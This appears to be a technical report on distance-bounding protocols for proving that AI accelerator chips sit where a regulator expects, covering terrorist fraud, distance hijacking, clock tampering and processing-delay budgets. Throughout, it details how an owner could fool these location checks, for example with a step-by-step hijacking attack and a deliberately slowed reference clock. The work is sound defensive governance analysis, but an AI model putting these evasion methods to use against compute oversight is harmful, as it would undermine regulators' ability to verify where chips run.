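Terrorist fraud depends on getting the session bits out of the distant device. In Avoine and colleagues' white-box model, the cheat has full access to the device's program and can change how it runs. In their black-box model, the cheat can neither observe nor alter the execution. A black-box cheat can give an accomplice only what the accomplice could get alone by sending challenges, so a terrorist fraud has the same chance of success as a mafia fraud. For an accelerator to fit the black-box model, its secret bits would have to stay in circuits that altered firmware cannot read. The accomplice's chance of success in Brands and Chaum's protocol would then drop from certainty to (1/2)^n.

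### Making the help expensive

Other designers accept that the distant device can give away its session bits, but make those bits expose its long-term key. The best-known example is the Swiss-Knife protocol, which Kim, Avoine and colleagues published in 2008. It keeps the two registers of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol but fills them differently. The answering device derives a fresh string of session bits from its long-term key and a random number, and puts that string in register 0. Register 1 holds the XOR of the string and the long-term key.

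Suppose four bits of the long-term key are 1011 and the session string is 0110. Register 0 is 0110 and register 1 is 1101. In an honest run, the device reveals a bit from only one register per round, and that bit looks random without the matching bit from the other register. To answer every challenge, an accomplice needs both registers, and the XOR of 0110 and 1101 is 1011, the long-term key.

The distant device could give the accomplice both bits for some rounds and only one bit for the others, which keeps the key bits for those other rounds secret. In each of those rounds, the accomplice can answer one of the two possible challenges and has to guess the other, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. In a run of 128 rounds with a 128-bit key, withholding one bit in 40 rounds cuts the accomplice's chance of success to about one in 100,000. It also leaves only 40 key bits unknown, or about a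 trillion possibilities, which a single accelerator could search quickly. If the device gives away only one complete register, it reveals nothing about its key, and the accomplice succeeds with probability (3/4)^n over n rounds, the rate Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua give for terrorist fraud against Swiss-Knife.

They give (3/4)^n for mafia fraud as well, while Swiss-Knife's designers claimed (1/2)^n. The protocol ends with a message, computed with the long-term key, that covers the challenges the device received. On a link without errors, the reader should be able to use this message to detect early questioning, just as with Brands and Chaum's signature, so the designers' figure seems better, at least if the reader tolerates no mistakes.

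Putting the long-term key into the timed bits may let outsiders extract it. An earlier protocol by Tu and Piramuthu had the same two registers but no final message about the challenges. An attacker could flip one challenge on its way to the device and see whether the reader accepted the run. If it did, the two registers agreed in that round and the key bit was 0; otherwise the key bit was 1. Repeating this for each round would reveal the whole key.

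Swiss-Knife's final message stops that attack, but *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2018) describes one that requires only eavesdropping. If the device uses the same random number twice, its registers are the same in both runs. In every round where the two challenges differ, the eavesdropper sees both register bits and can calculate the key bit. The attack assumes short random numbers, such as the 16-bit or 32-bit ones in cheap radio tags. A device with 32-bit numbers would probably repeat one within about 77,000 runs, or less than two months at one run a minute. An accelerator can easily use 128-bit numbers, which make a repeat so unlikely that the attack fails.

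Peris-Lopez and colleagues designed a replacement called Hitomi, which derives its registers from three random numbers. After its first publication, *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Sohizadeh Abyaneh, 2011) showed how to break it. An attacker who poses as the reader and queries the device about 280 times recovers a 128-bit key with about 90 per cent probability. Longer random numbers would not stop this attack, because it exploits the way Hitomi computes one register's session bits from the other's. The attack works only if the device answers readers that have not proved their identity, so an accelerator should demand this proof before it starts a run.

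Swiss-Knife also needs the timing device to hold the answering device's long-term key, which is acceptable for a door and a badge but awkward for two accelerators with the same owner. In 2005, Bussard and Bagga proposed a version for public-key cryptography. Their device splits its private key into two parts, a one-time key and the private key encrypted with it, and later proves that the timed bits came from those parts. Peris-Lopez and colleagues considered this too demanding for low-cost tags, though an accelerator could handle it easily. But Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua report a later analysis which found that stopping terrorist fraud requires three parts rather than two. SKI, a family of protocols from 2013, comes with security proofs but does not lower an attacker's odds of success.

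None of these designs prevents the distant device from giving its key to the accomplice. They rely on the device's owner not wanting to share the key, because the accomplice could then impersonate the device at will. An owner who holds both devices has no such reason to withhold it.

### What counts as terrorist fraud

Researchers disagree about the definition of terrorist fraud, and so about which protocols resist it. Avoine and colleagues require that the device's help give the accomplice no advantage in future attacks. Peris-Lopez and colleagues require only that the long-term key stay secret. Sohizadeh Abyaneh describes the help as information that lets the accomplice impersonate the device a limited number of times.

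The definition of terrorist fraud matters when the help leaks part of a key. Suppose an accomplice passes a run of the protocol and learns 30 of the 128 key bits. The key as a whole is still secret, so under Peris-Lopez and colleagues' definition this is a terrorist fraud and the protocol has failed. Under Avoine and colleagues' definition it is not, because the accomplice has gained a lasting advantage, so the protocol can still count as resistant.

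Cremers and colleagues drop the condition on the key and define the fraud by its participants, a dishonest device and dishonest helpers. But they treat a device and its key as the same thing. If the owner of a distant accelerator extracts its device key and loads it into an emulator in the rack, a short distance counts as correct because the key is in the rack. Their formal proofs also treat all dishonest devices as one party, so a claim that a particular dishonest device is within 3 metres counts as valid if any dishonest device is. This suits the study of hijacking, but such a proof gives no assurance against an owner with an accomplice board in the rack.

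It is also unclear whether anyone has solved the problem. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no solution existed. A year later, two of them called Swiss-Knife resistant "to some extent" in the comparison they wrote with Mauw. The strictest reading is the useful one for a regulator who wants to detect relocated accelerators, because the regulator needs to find out whether the chip itself is in the hall, and a protocol that only makes cheating unattractive does not establish that.

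### Hijacking in a rack full of honest neighbours

Hijacking needs no accomplice. It only needs an honest chip near the timing chip, and a rack has many of them. Suppose chips A and B should both be next to the timing chip, but the owner has moved A abroad and altered its firmware, leaving B untouched in the rack. The owner can then attack Brands and Chaum's basic protocol as follows.

1. The owner starts a run in A's name but routes the messages to B.
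2. B sends a commitment and answers every challenge correctly and on time.
3. B opens its commitment and signs the challenges and replies. The owner withholds this message from the timing chip and forwards its contents to A.
4. A signs the same contents with its own device key, and the owner delivers the result to the timing chip.

The timing chip receives a valid commitment, correct, fast replies and A's genuine signature, so it reports that A is near. The attack works every time and at any distance. Over radio, the attacker has to jam B's last message, but an owner who controls the cable can hold it back. One untouched chip could in principle stand in for hundreds of missing ones, one after another, if the missing chips run altered firmware or the owner has extracted their keys.

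Cremers and colleagues found hijacking attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined, including all three versions of Brands and Chaum's. They found none on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol or on Swiss-Knife. In both, the device's own key determines the timed bits, so B's replies are wrong for a run in A's name. Testing for the three older frauds would not have revealed this weakness, since Brands and Chaum's protocol gives the best possible odds against mafia and distance fraud. Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua noted in 2015 that analyses usually disregarded hijacking, and their own comparison left it out.

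Encrypting the slow messages so that the owner cannot read or replace them does not prevent the fraud, because A can pose as a timing device and ask B to prove its distance. B then sends its commitment and final message to A over the encrypted channel, and A passes them on as its own. The timed bits travel outside that channel, so B's replies still reach the real timing chip.

Another idea is to XOR the chip's identity directly into the replies. But two identities may differ in only a few bits, since neighbouring chips from one batch could have similar serial numbers. Over radio, a distant attacker has to guess the replies in the rounds where the identities differ and overpower B's signal, so with three differing bits the attack works one time in eight. On a cable the odds are probably worse for the verifier, because the owner can see in advance where the two identities differ, and a simple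 circuit beside B could invert those replies.

Cremers and colleagues propose two repairs that work. In one, the answering chip combines each challenge with a bit of a hash computed from its identity and its secret random number. An attacker cannot work out the difference between A's hash and B's without the secret number, which B does not reveal until the fast phase is over. The chip computes the hash before the clock starts, so this doesn't slow the replies.

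The other repair is to include the identity in the commitment. B's commitment then names B, so A cannot present it as its own. To make a matching commitment with its own identity, A would need B's secret bits before the fast phase, when B has not yet revealed them. Neither repair adds a message or a cryptographic operation. The two-chip version of Brands and Chaum's protocol above already uses the second repair, because its commitment includes both chips' identities.

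Cremers and colleagues show that even Hancke and Kuhn's protocol can be vulnerable to hijacking if an honest device nearby runs another protocol with compatible timed messages. A data centre with several generations of accelerators would face this risk unless all of them used the same protocol.

The table gives the chance that each fraud passes a single run of n rounds on a link without errors.

| Fraud | Honest parties | Dishonest parties | Brands and Chaum | Hancke and Kuhn |
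|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | Timing chip, distant answering chip | Third party between them | (1/2)^n | (3/4)^n |
| Distance fraud | Timing chip | Distant answering chip | (1/2)^n | (3/4)^n, or more if the owner can choose among random numbers |
| Terrorist fraud | Timing chip | Distant answering chip, accomplice near the timing chip | 1 | 1 |
| Distance hijacking | Timing chip, nearby chip | Distant answering chip | 1 in the basic version; no known attack once the commitment includes the identity | No known attack if all chips run this protocol |

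## How precisely can a chip time a reply, and who controls its clock?

The odds in the table above assume that the timing chip measures every round trip correctly. Each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance, so a timer that reads 100 nanoseconds too low makes the other chip appear 15 metres closer than it is. Some of this error comes from the timer's design, and the owner can cause more if they also supply the clock that drives the timer.

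### Resolution, jitter and accuracy

Most timers count the ticks of a clock. *Resolution* is the smallest step a timer can register. An Nvidia B200 GPU running at 1.97 GHz ticks every 0.51 nanoseconds, long enough for light to travel 7.6 centimetres and back. The counter does not show where within a tick the challenge left or the reply arrived. If it advances by 50 ticks, the true time lies anywhere between 49 and 51 ticks, or 24.9 to 25.9 nanoseconds. A cautious checker assumes the longest possible time, 51 ticks.

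*Jitter* is the random variation between repeated measurements of the same interval. Engineers usually state it as a root-mean-square (RMS) value, which is roughly the typical size of the error. With an RMS jitter of 1 nanosecond, about a third of distance estimates are off by more than 15 centimetres.

*Accuracy* is how close the readings are to the true time on average. A clock that runs 1 per cent slow can have fine resolution and almost no jitter, but it reads 100 nanoseconds as 99.

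### Counters, packets and delay lines

A program running on an Nvidia GPU can read two timers. One is a global timer that counts in nanoseconds but advances only every 32 nanoseconds on the H100 generation and later, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Question about Nsight Tools Timestamping Mechanism and Clock Sources*. On older GPUs it normally advances once every microsecond. The other timer is much finer and counts the cycles of the GPU's core clock. According to another thread, *Questions about "globaltimer", functionality, accessing and configuring*, the GPU's many small processors do not keep their cycle counters synchronised, so a program would have to take its start and end readings on the same processor.

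Network cards can timestamp messages too. A timestamp taken in software includes any delay before the operating system handles the message. Stanton (2026), in *System-Level View of End-to-End Time Synchronization*, recommends taking timestamps in the card's physical layer, the circuits that turn bits into signals on the cable. *Supporting Deterministic Traffic on Standard NICs* (2025) reports that the clocks at the two ends of a single network hop agreed to about 15 nanoseconds with hardware timestamps and to between 0.5 and 6.9 microseconds with software ones.

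Precision Time Measurement (PTM) brings hardware timestamps to PCIe. A device sends a request at time t1, the other end receives it at t2 and answers at t3, and the device receives the answer at t4. The other end also reports how long it held the request, t3 − t2. The device then calculates the delay of the link in one direction:

link delay = ((t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)) / 2

This closely resembles distance bounding, but the device subtracts whatever holding time the other end reports, and nothing in the exchange depends on a secret. A dishonest device at the other end could therefore report a longer holding time and seem closer. PTM's precision also varies between products. Stanton shows measurements from an Intel Atom processor in which the clocks disagreed by 2 nanoseconds on average with PTM. Without it, the average was about 500 nanoseconds on an idle machine and 1,300 on a busy one. Intel's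 (2025) user guide for one of its programmable chips specifies only ±50 nanoseconds, or ±100 if the two devices use separate clocks.

White Rabbit, a protocol from the particle physics laboratory CERN, synchronises clocks over optical fibre far more tightly. It sends the clock frequency through the fibre, continuously measures the fibre's delay, and compares the phases of the incoming and local clocks, which reveals differences much smaller than one tick. In *Laser Synchronisation Over One Hundred Kilometers With Stability at Picosecond Scale* (2026), Renaux, Chiche and colleagues used it to lock a laser to a reference through 100 kilometres of fibre, with an accuracy of ±20 picoseconds (a picosecond is a thousandth of a nanosecond). The same electronics record the arrival of outside events only in steps of 4 nanoseconds, or 60 centimetres, so precise synchronisation does not guarantee precise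 timestamps.

A time-to-digital converter measures the fraction of a tick that a counter misses. *FPGA-based TDC for SiPM Timing and Amplitude Measurements* (2026) describes a common design, the tapped delay line. The incoming signal runs down a chain of delay elements called taps, and at the next clock tick the circuit records how many it has passed. If each tap takes 5 picoseconds and the signal has passed 40 of them, it arrived 200 picoseconds before the tick. The delay varies slightly from tap to tap, so the converter needs calibration.

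Programmable chips already achieve this precision. *Delay Time Characterization on FPGA* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a resolution of 1.15 picoseconds, and *A 64-Channel Precision Time-to-Digital Converter with Average 4.77 ps RMS* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes 64 channels on an older chip. Some detector chips have converters built in. *Below 100 ps CTR using FastIC+* (2025) describes a chip for medical scanners that uses 16 evenly shifted copies of a 1.28 GHz clock, which gives steps of about 49 picoseconds. *A brief history of Timing* (2026) reports that a detector chip made with a 28-nanometre process reached about 7 picoseconds. Accelerator makers use more advanced manufacturing processes than these, so they could probably include a similar circuit, though nobody appears to have published a test of one on an accelerator's link.

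The table converts times to distances at 15 centimetres per nanosecond. The figures for network cards, PTM and White Rabbit describe how closely two clocks agree, so they are only a rough guide to the error in timing a round trip.

| Timer | Published figure | Equivalent distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU global timer, before the H100 | 1 microsecond steps | 150 m | *Question about Nsight Tools Timestamping Mechanism and Clock Sources* |
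| GPU global timer, H100 and later | 32 ns steps | 4.8 m | *Question about Nsight Tools Timestamping Mechanism and Clock Sources* |
| Packet timestamps in software | 1–100 microseconds | 150 m to 15 km | Stanton |
| Packet timestamps in hardware | About 10 ns | 1.5 m | Stanton |
| PTM on an Intel Atom | 2 ns on average, 15 ns at worst | 30 cm, 2.3 m | Stanton |
| White Rabbit over 100 km | ±20 ps accuracy | 3 mm | Renaux and colleagues |
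| Converter on a 28 nm programmable chip | 4.77 ps RMS | 0.7 mm | Liang and colleagues |
| Converter on a 16 nm programmable chip | 3.38 ps RMS | 0.5 mm | Park and colleagues |

### Why one clock is enough

The timing chip reads the same clock when it sends the challenge and when it receives the reply. If that clock is three hours wrong, both readings are off by the same amount, so the difference between them is still correct. The answering chip does not need a clock for this calculation.

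Timing a one-way message would require two synchronised clocks, and each nanosecond of difference between them would shift the measured distance by 30 centimetres. An owner could also interfere with the synchronisation, because network time protocols assume that messages take equally long in both directions. *Nanoseconds Timing System Based on IEEE 1588 FPGA Implementation* (2018) notes that half of any difference becomes clock error. Making the fibre 10 metres longer in one direction would add about 50 nanoseconds of travel and push the clocks 25 nanoseconds apart. In a round-trip test, the extra fibre would delay the reply by 50 nanoseconds and make the chip seem farther away.

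The speed of the clock still matters, but a clock that nobody has tampered with is accurate enough. The standard for ultra-wideband radio, which some car keys use to measure distance, allows clocks to run up to 20 parts per million fast or slow. Over 100 nanoseconds, that is a timing error of 2 picoseconds, which changes the measured distance by 0.3 millimetres.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

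Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error in proportion to the square root of the number of repeats, so the average of 100 readings with 1 nanosecond of jitter has a jitter of about 0.1 nanoseconds. Averaging can also give a result finer than the timer's resolution. If a round trip lasts 20.3 ticks and starts at a random point within a tick, the counter will show 20 about 70 per cent of the time and 21 the rest, for an average of 20.3.

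Averaging does not remove errors that are the same every time, such as those from a slow clock or an uncalibrated delay in the electronics, and it handles slow drift badly. In the laser experiment, the timing varied by about 1.3 picoseconds within a second but by 5.5 picoseconds over half a day. Renaux and colleagues saw the measured time rise and fall roughly hourly, probably because the room's air conditioning was switching on and off.

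Averaging is also unsafe against a dishonest owner, as the early replies in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol showed. Taking the fastest round, as is usual when locating computers on the internet, would be worse, because a distant chip could answer 127 rounds honestly, send one guessed reply early, and pass half the time.

A checker who uses the longest round must set a threshold that allows for jitter. Suppose the timing errors follow a normal distribution and an honest pair of chips should fail no more than one in a thousand runs of 128 rounds. The threshold must then be about 4.3 times the RMS jitter above the average reply time. This adds 65 centimetres to the distance bound if the jitter is 1 nanosecond, or 3 millimetres if it is 5 picoseconds, as with a good converter.

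### Timing inside a single GPU

Alpay and Alpay, whose location test came up earlier, also measured how steadily GPUs time their own memory. They rented five Nvidia models: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Their program puts one task on each of the GPU's small processors and lets only one task take timings at a time. Each task counts the cycles it takes to read a chain of memory addresses, where each read has to finish before the next can start. This produces a map of the delay between every processor and several regions of memory.

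The RTX 5090 ran fully loaded for six hours while a delay map was recorded every minute. For the typical processor, the delay varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025 per cent of an average read. At the GPU's clock speed, 0.09 cycles is about 36 picoseconds, or 5 millimetres of distance. The counter shows only whole cycles, so this precision must come from averaging many reads.

The B200 consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, joined in one package. Alpay and Alpay read 64 addresses spread across most of its memory, bypassing the caches, and sorted the 148 processors by their delays into two groups of 74. A read took 278 cycles within the same die and 308 cycles to the other die. Crossing between dies therefore added 30 cycles, which they give as 15.5 nanoseconds. The distance formula would convert this delay to 2.3 metres, although the two dies sit side by side.

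The extra time comes from the circuits along the way, since the distance is far too short to explain it. The H200's main processor is a single die, but its second-level cache has two halves, and crossing between them added 31 cycles. Even a read within one die of the B200 takes about 141 nanoseconds, which the formula would convert to 21 metres. A proximity test that ran as an ordinary GPU program could therefore detect tiny changes in reply time without giving a tight limit on distance.

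These results need some caution. The study is a preprint, and its measurements come from GPUs rented for a limited time. Alpay and Alpay describe the 30-cycle crossing as 342 times larger than the jitter, but they measured the jitter on the RTX 5090 and the crossing on the B200. They also suggest that the delay map can serve as a fingerprint, and a simple classifier matched every processor of the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 to the right GPU. But those are different products, with different processor counts and cache sizes. The test does not show that the method could tell one B200 from another, which a verifier would need to do in a hall full of identical chips. For that, Alpay and Alpay cite earlier work by others.

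### When the owner supplies the clock

A chip usually makes its fast internal clock by multiplying a slower reference signal that reaches it from the circuit board. The owner controls the board and can replace that signal. If the reference runs 1 per cent slow, every tick lasts 1 per cent too long and the timing chip counts too few of them. A reply that takes 100 nanoseconds reads as 99, and 15 centimetres disappear. In general, if the clock is slow by a fraction s and the true round-trip time is t, the hidden distance is

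c × s × t / 2

The error grows with the whole measured time, including the delay inside the answering chip. In the earlier example, the round trip between two chips 3 metres apart takes 26 nanoseconds, so a clock that runs 1 per cent slow makes them seem 4 centimetres closer than they are. With the same clock, the error would be 1.5 metres if the reply took a microsecond and 1.5 kilometres if it took a millisecond.

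The owner gains less if both chips run on the same slow reference clock. The answering chip then also takes 1 per cent longer over each operation, so the timing chip measures the processing delay correctly and underestimates only the travel time. For chips 3 metres apart, this hides 3 centimetres. An owner who has moved the answering chip to another building would give it a separate clock, so the verifier should assume the larger error.

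Raw cycle counts are much easier to manipulate. In the forum thread *Does %clock measure actual GPU cycles, or what?*, a user describes a graphics card whose core clock ranges from 135 to 953 MHz, and the reply confirms that the cycle counter follows that clock. At the lowest speed, 100 nanoseconds last about 13.5 cycles. A verifier who assumed the highest speed would convert this to 14 nanoseconds and underestimate the distance by almost 13 metres. A signed report should therefore include evidence of the clock's frequency with every cycle count.

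An owner may be able to change the time a program reads without touching any hardware. Many servers can run programs in a protected area that the operating system cannot read, but these programs usually take the time from a counter outside it. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), the software that manages virtual machines can add an offset to an Intel processor's time counter and multiply it by a chosen factor. *Triad* (2023) points out that the operating system can also interrupt a protected program for any length of time, and the program cannot tell how long.

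A separate security chip does not necessarily provide a trustworthy clock. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) reports that the owner of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, can make its clock run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. On a 100-nanosecond round trip, a clock running 32.5 per cent slow would make the chips seem almost 5 metres closer than they are. *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) explains that Linux also lets programs adjust the precise clock on a network card, because synchronisation software needs to correct it.

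GPUs currently offer little protection against timer tampering. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's on-device counters. A proximity proof would need a timer circuit that neither the host nor the chip's ordinary firmware can adjust, and the timer's reading would have to go directly into the signed report.

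Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun (2023), in *Time for Change*, shortened the distances measured by ultra-wideband radio chips, of the kind used in car keys, by making one device's clock appear slow. In the simplest version of that system, one device measures a round trip and subtracts the time the other waited before replying, often several milliseconds. It estimates the speed of the other device's clock from the radio frequency of the reply and corrects the waiting time to match. Anliker and colleagues replayed the reply at a slightly lower frequency, so the first device overestimated the wait and subtracted too much. With a waiting time of 5 milliseconds, devices 10 metres apart measured a distance of zero.

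The attack depends on the long wait. By their formula, a false clock difference of 40 parts per million hides 12 metres of distance when the wait is 2 milliseconds, but only 0.6 millimetres when it is 100 nanoseconds. A timing chip can avoid the problem altogether by never using anything it receives from the other side to correct its measurements.

### Catching a slow clock

A remote verifier can check a clock's speed by asking the chip for signed readings of its counter an hour apart. A clock running 1 per cent slow would be 36 seconds behind, which the verifier would notice even if internet delays varied by a tenth of a second. This catches an owner who always runs the clock slow. But the test's 128 rounds of 26 nanoseconds last only 3.3 microseconds. If the owner slowed the clock by 1 per cent just for the test, it would lose 33 nanoseconds, too little for a remote verifier to detect.

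The mutual timing described earlier exposes a single slowed clock only if the timers are precise enough. If the round trip takes 26 nanoseconds and one clock is 1 per cent slow, the two readings differ by 0.26 nanoseconds. This is about half a tick of the B200's clock, so a cycle counter could miss it, while a time-to-digital converter would detect it. Mutual timing fails if the owner slows both clocks equally, because the two readings still match. Anliker and colleagues consider a similar check for radio chips, in which the two devices compare their estimates of each other's clock speed. They reject it because an attacker can alter both messages to match.

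The timing chip needs to check the reference against something the owner does not supply. This could be an oscillator made entirely from circuits on the chip, or the taps of a delay line. Suppose a signal normally passes 400 taps in one clock period. If the owner slows the reference by 1 per cent, the period gets longer and the signal passes 404. The chip could count the taps during the fast phase and refuse to sign a report if the number changed.

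The speed of on-chip circuits depends on voltage and temperature. An owner who slowed the reference by 1 per cent could therefore try to keep the count at 400 by heating the chip or lowering its supply voltage, to slow the taps by the same amount. To detect this, the chip would need its own voltage and temperature sensors, and the check would only be as good as their calibration.

A quartz crystal sealed inside the chip's package would be a better reference, and the tamper-proof flexHEG enclosure could hold one. An error of 20 parts per million, the most the ultra-wideband standard allows, would hide only 3 millimetres of distance on a round trip of a microsecond. The owner could still heat or cool the enclosure, but temperature normally changes a crystal's frequency by parts per million rather than by per cent. To change the frequency further, the owner would have to open the enclosure or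 break into the chip.

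## How much distance can an attacker hide in the processing delay?

A timing chip with a good converter and a trustworthy clock can time a round trip to within a few picoseconds, but most of that time may have little to do with distance. A signal between two chips 30 centimetres apart takes about 3 nanoseconds to travel there and back, while the electronics of a modern accelerator link probably take tens of nanoseconds at least. With a good timer, a cheating owner therefore has most to gain from this processing delay.

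### Where the time goes

A challenge that travels over an ordinary accelerator link goes through these stages.

1. The timing chip packs the challenge into a frame with a header and a checksum. It also adds redundant bits that let the receiver repair errors, which engineers call forward error correction.
2. A serialiser turns the frame, which the chip handles many bits at a time, into a stream of bits on each lane of the link.
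3. The signal travels along the wire and, in many servers, through a switch.
4. In the answering chip, a deserialiser collects the bits into words again. The error-correction decoder waits for a complete block and repairs it.
5. The reply logic works out the reply from the challenge.
6. The reply travels back through the same stages.

Estimates for these stages are rough. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) splits the delay between accelerators into transmitter, receiver, switch and the steps inside the GPU to set up a simulator. It assumes 300 nanoseconds for a switch without other traffic, citing the specification of UALink, an open standard for accelerator links. It calls the division between the parts "educated guesses", and gives the receiver more time than the transmitter because decoding the error correction is slow. These guesses are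 good enough for a simulation, but a verifier would need measured delays for each chip model to set an acceptance threshold, and the shortest delay matters as much as the typical one.

Running the reply logic as a program would add much more delay. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured 29 clock cycles for a program on an Nvidia GPU of the H100's generation to reach data in a processor's own shared memory, 181 for a neighbouring processor's and 1,110 for passing data through the GPU's main memory. At about 2 GHz, those are 15, 90 and 555 nanoseconds, and the last corresponds to 83 metres of distance.

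A reply sent by the GPU itself is slower still. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) describes a test in which a small Nvidia computer forwarded messages over a 10-gigabit network link. The median delay was 2.74 microseconds when the main processor forwarded them and 6.40 microseconds when the GPU did. One GPU reply in a hundred took 245 microseconds or longer. A time limit that accepted 99 per cent of the GPU's replies would let an attacker with fast electronics hide more than 36 kilometres of distance.

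### An illustrative budget

The example below uses invented round numbers to illustrate the calculation. Two chips sit 30 centimetres apart on a copper cable with no switch. The signal takes 2.9 nanoseconds for the round trip and the electronics take 100 nanoseconds, so an honest reply takes 102.9 nanoseconds. The verifier sets the acceptance threshold at 110 nanoseconds to allow for jitter and differences between chips.

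| Stage | Intact answering chip | Fast device in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Timing chip's circuits between its timer and its pins | 10 ns | 10 ns |
| Receiving and decoding the challenge | 50 ns | 4 ns |
| Working out the reply | 10 ns | 1 ns |
| Encoding and sending the reply | 30 ns | 5 ns |
| Total processing | 100 ns | 20 ns |
| Slack under a 110 ns threshold | 10 ns | 90 ns |
| Greatest distance at the speed of light | 1.5 m | 13.5 m |

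Suppose the owner moves an intact accelerator and connects it through a relay. The accelerator still needs its usual 100 nanoseconds to process a reply. Even if the relay carries signals at the speed of light and adds no delay, only 10 nanoseconds of the round trip are left for travel, so the chip can be at most 1.5 metres away.

An owner who has extracted the device key could build an emulator with faster electronics. Clulow and colleagues point out that such a device need not follow the rules of the link, so it can ignore the checksum at the end of the challenge and send the header of its reply while still working out the contents. If it cuts total processing to 20 nanoseconds, 90 nanoseconds are left for the signal's round trip, and it can be 13.5 metres away. Altered firmware on a real accelerator would probably gain less, because the decoder and the serialiser are fixed circuits.

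The slack for a relay therefore depends on how long the real chip takes, while the slack for a distance fraud or a terrorist fraud depends on the shortest time that any device could achieve. In a terrorist fraud, if the protocol keeps the accomplice from getting the session bits in advance, the accomplice can use the 90 spare nanoseconds to ask the distant chip for help. If the accomplice already has the session bits, as in Brands and Chaum's protocol, the distant chip can be anywhere, and the 13.5 metres limit only the accomplice's distance.

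Calibration helps mainly against the relay. A verifier who measured this pair of chips during an inspection could lower the threshold to 103.5 nanoseconds. That would cut the limit for an intact chip from 1.5 metres to about 50 centimetres, but the emulator's limit would fall only from 13.5 metres to 12.5.

*Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) reports that a prototype radio channel Hancke built for contactless cards gave a distance limit of 1 metre for a trusted card and 11 metres for an untrusted one. The card's processing took 40 nanoseconds. It also states that processing time has to vary as little as possible, because the verifier must allow for the variation and a relay can exploit it.

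A switch makes both limits much worse. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) describes how the GPUs in a server or rack communicate through switches such as Nvidia's NVSwitch. The challenge and the reply would each cross the switch once, which adds 600 nanoseconds if one crossing takes 300. This delay does not protect against a relay, because it occurs outside both chips and the owner can bypass the switch by connecting them directly. If the verifier raised the threshold to 710 nanoseconds to allow for this delay, an intact chip could be about 92 metres away and the emulator about 104. A switch with its own device key could avoid this problem by timing each chip itself.

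### Early detection and late commitment

The 1.5-metre limit applies to a relay that passes each signal on as it arrives. Clulow and colleagues described how an attacker could exceed it against radio receivers, which usually take longer over each bit than they need to.

A receiver adds up the signal over the whole bit so that random noise averages out. An attacker with a clearer signal can decide the bit's value sooner, which Clulow and colleagues call *early bit detection*. If the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio is five times what an ordinary receiver needs, the first fifth of the bit is enough. In their illustration with ten noisy bits, deciding after a fifth of each bit produced one error.

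An attacker can also commit to a bit late, starting to send it before learning its value. The transmitter sends nothing for the first four fifths of the bit, then sends the right value at five times the usual amplitude. An ordinary receiver adds up the signal over the whole bit, so it gets the usual total and decodes the bit as normal. A relay that uses both techniques recovers part of each bit's duration, which it can use to hide extra distance.

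Hancke and Kuhn (2008), in *Attacks on Time-of-Flight Distance Bounding Channels*, tried late commitment on two commercial radio receivers. On one, they could still change a bit's value about 22 microseconds into its transmission, and on the other about 2.5 microseconds in. They convert these times to 6.6 kilometres and 750 metres, the distances light travels one way. A relay that had to carry a signal both ways would gain half the distance.

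The distance an attacker can gain by detecting a symbol early depends on the length of the *symbol*, the shortest stretch of signal that carries data. Clulow and colleagues give the example of a sensor radio whose bits last 26 microseconds each, long enough for the signal to travel 7.8 kilometres. A lane that carries 106.25 gigabits per second usually packs two bits into a symbol of 19 picoseconds, which could hide less than 3 millimetres of distance. Early detection of single symbols is therefore no threat between two accelerators.

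Error correction gives an attacker much more time in which to hide distance, because the decoder releases nothing until a whole block has arrived and repairs some wrong bits along the way. The attacker could start sending a block before learning the challenge, then use the redundant bits at the end to determine how it decodes. In their principles for distance bounding, Clulow and colleagues therefore rule out error correction in the timed messages. They recommend sending a single bit to which the receiver can react instantly, keeping its symbol as short as possible, and choosing a protocol that tolerates wrong bits.

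A common Ethernet error-correcting code for lanes of this speed uses blocks of 5,440 bits. One block on a single lane lasts about 51 nanoseconds, which could hide up to 7.7 metres of distance. In the illustrative budget, if the attacker could recover all of that time, the distance limit for an intact chip would rise from 1.5 metres to about 9. The limit would rise further if the reply also travelled in a block and the timing chip stopped its timer only after decoding it.

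Accelerator links do not all use this code. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) describes designs that reduce error-correction overhead to meet latency targets, such as Huawei's UB 2.0 link, which uses 128-symbol blocks. If each symbol is one byte, a block on a lane of the same speed lasts under 10 nanoseconds, enough to hide 1.4 metres. Spreading a block over several lanes also shortens it, so four lanes would cut the 5,440-bit block to 13 nanoseconds, or 1.9 metres. Some links interleave several blocks to cope with bursts of errors, which lengthens the wait. A verifier therefore has to know the exact link mode, and the signed report should include it.

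The protocol can remove much of this gain, even if the link keeps its error correction, by having the timing chip fill the whole block with unpredictable bits and the answering chip sign everything it received. An attacker who started sending the block early would have to guess almost all of it, far more than the code can repair. This defence follows from how such codes work, but would need testing on a real link. It would not stop an emulator, which could still read the bits without waiting for the decoder.

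### Overclocked chips and analogue relays

An owner can also make an intact chip faster. Many contactless cards take their clock from the reader's radio signal, so whoever supplies the signal controls the card's speed. In the 2008 paper, Hancke and Kuhn sped up a card this way and received its reply 10 microseconds earlier than normal, enough to make the card seem 1.5 kilometres closer than it was.

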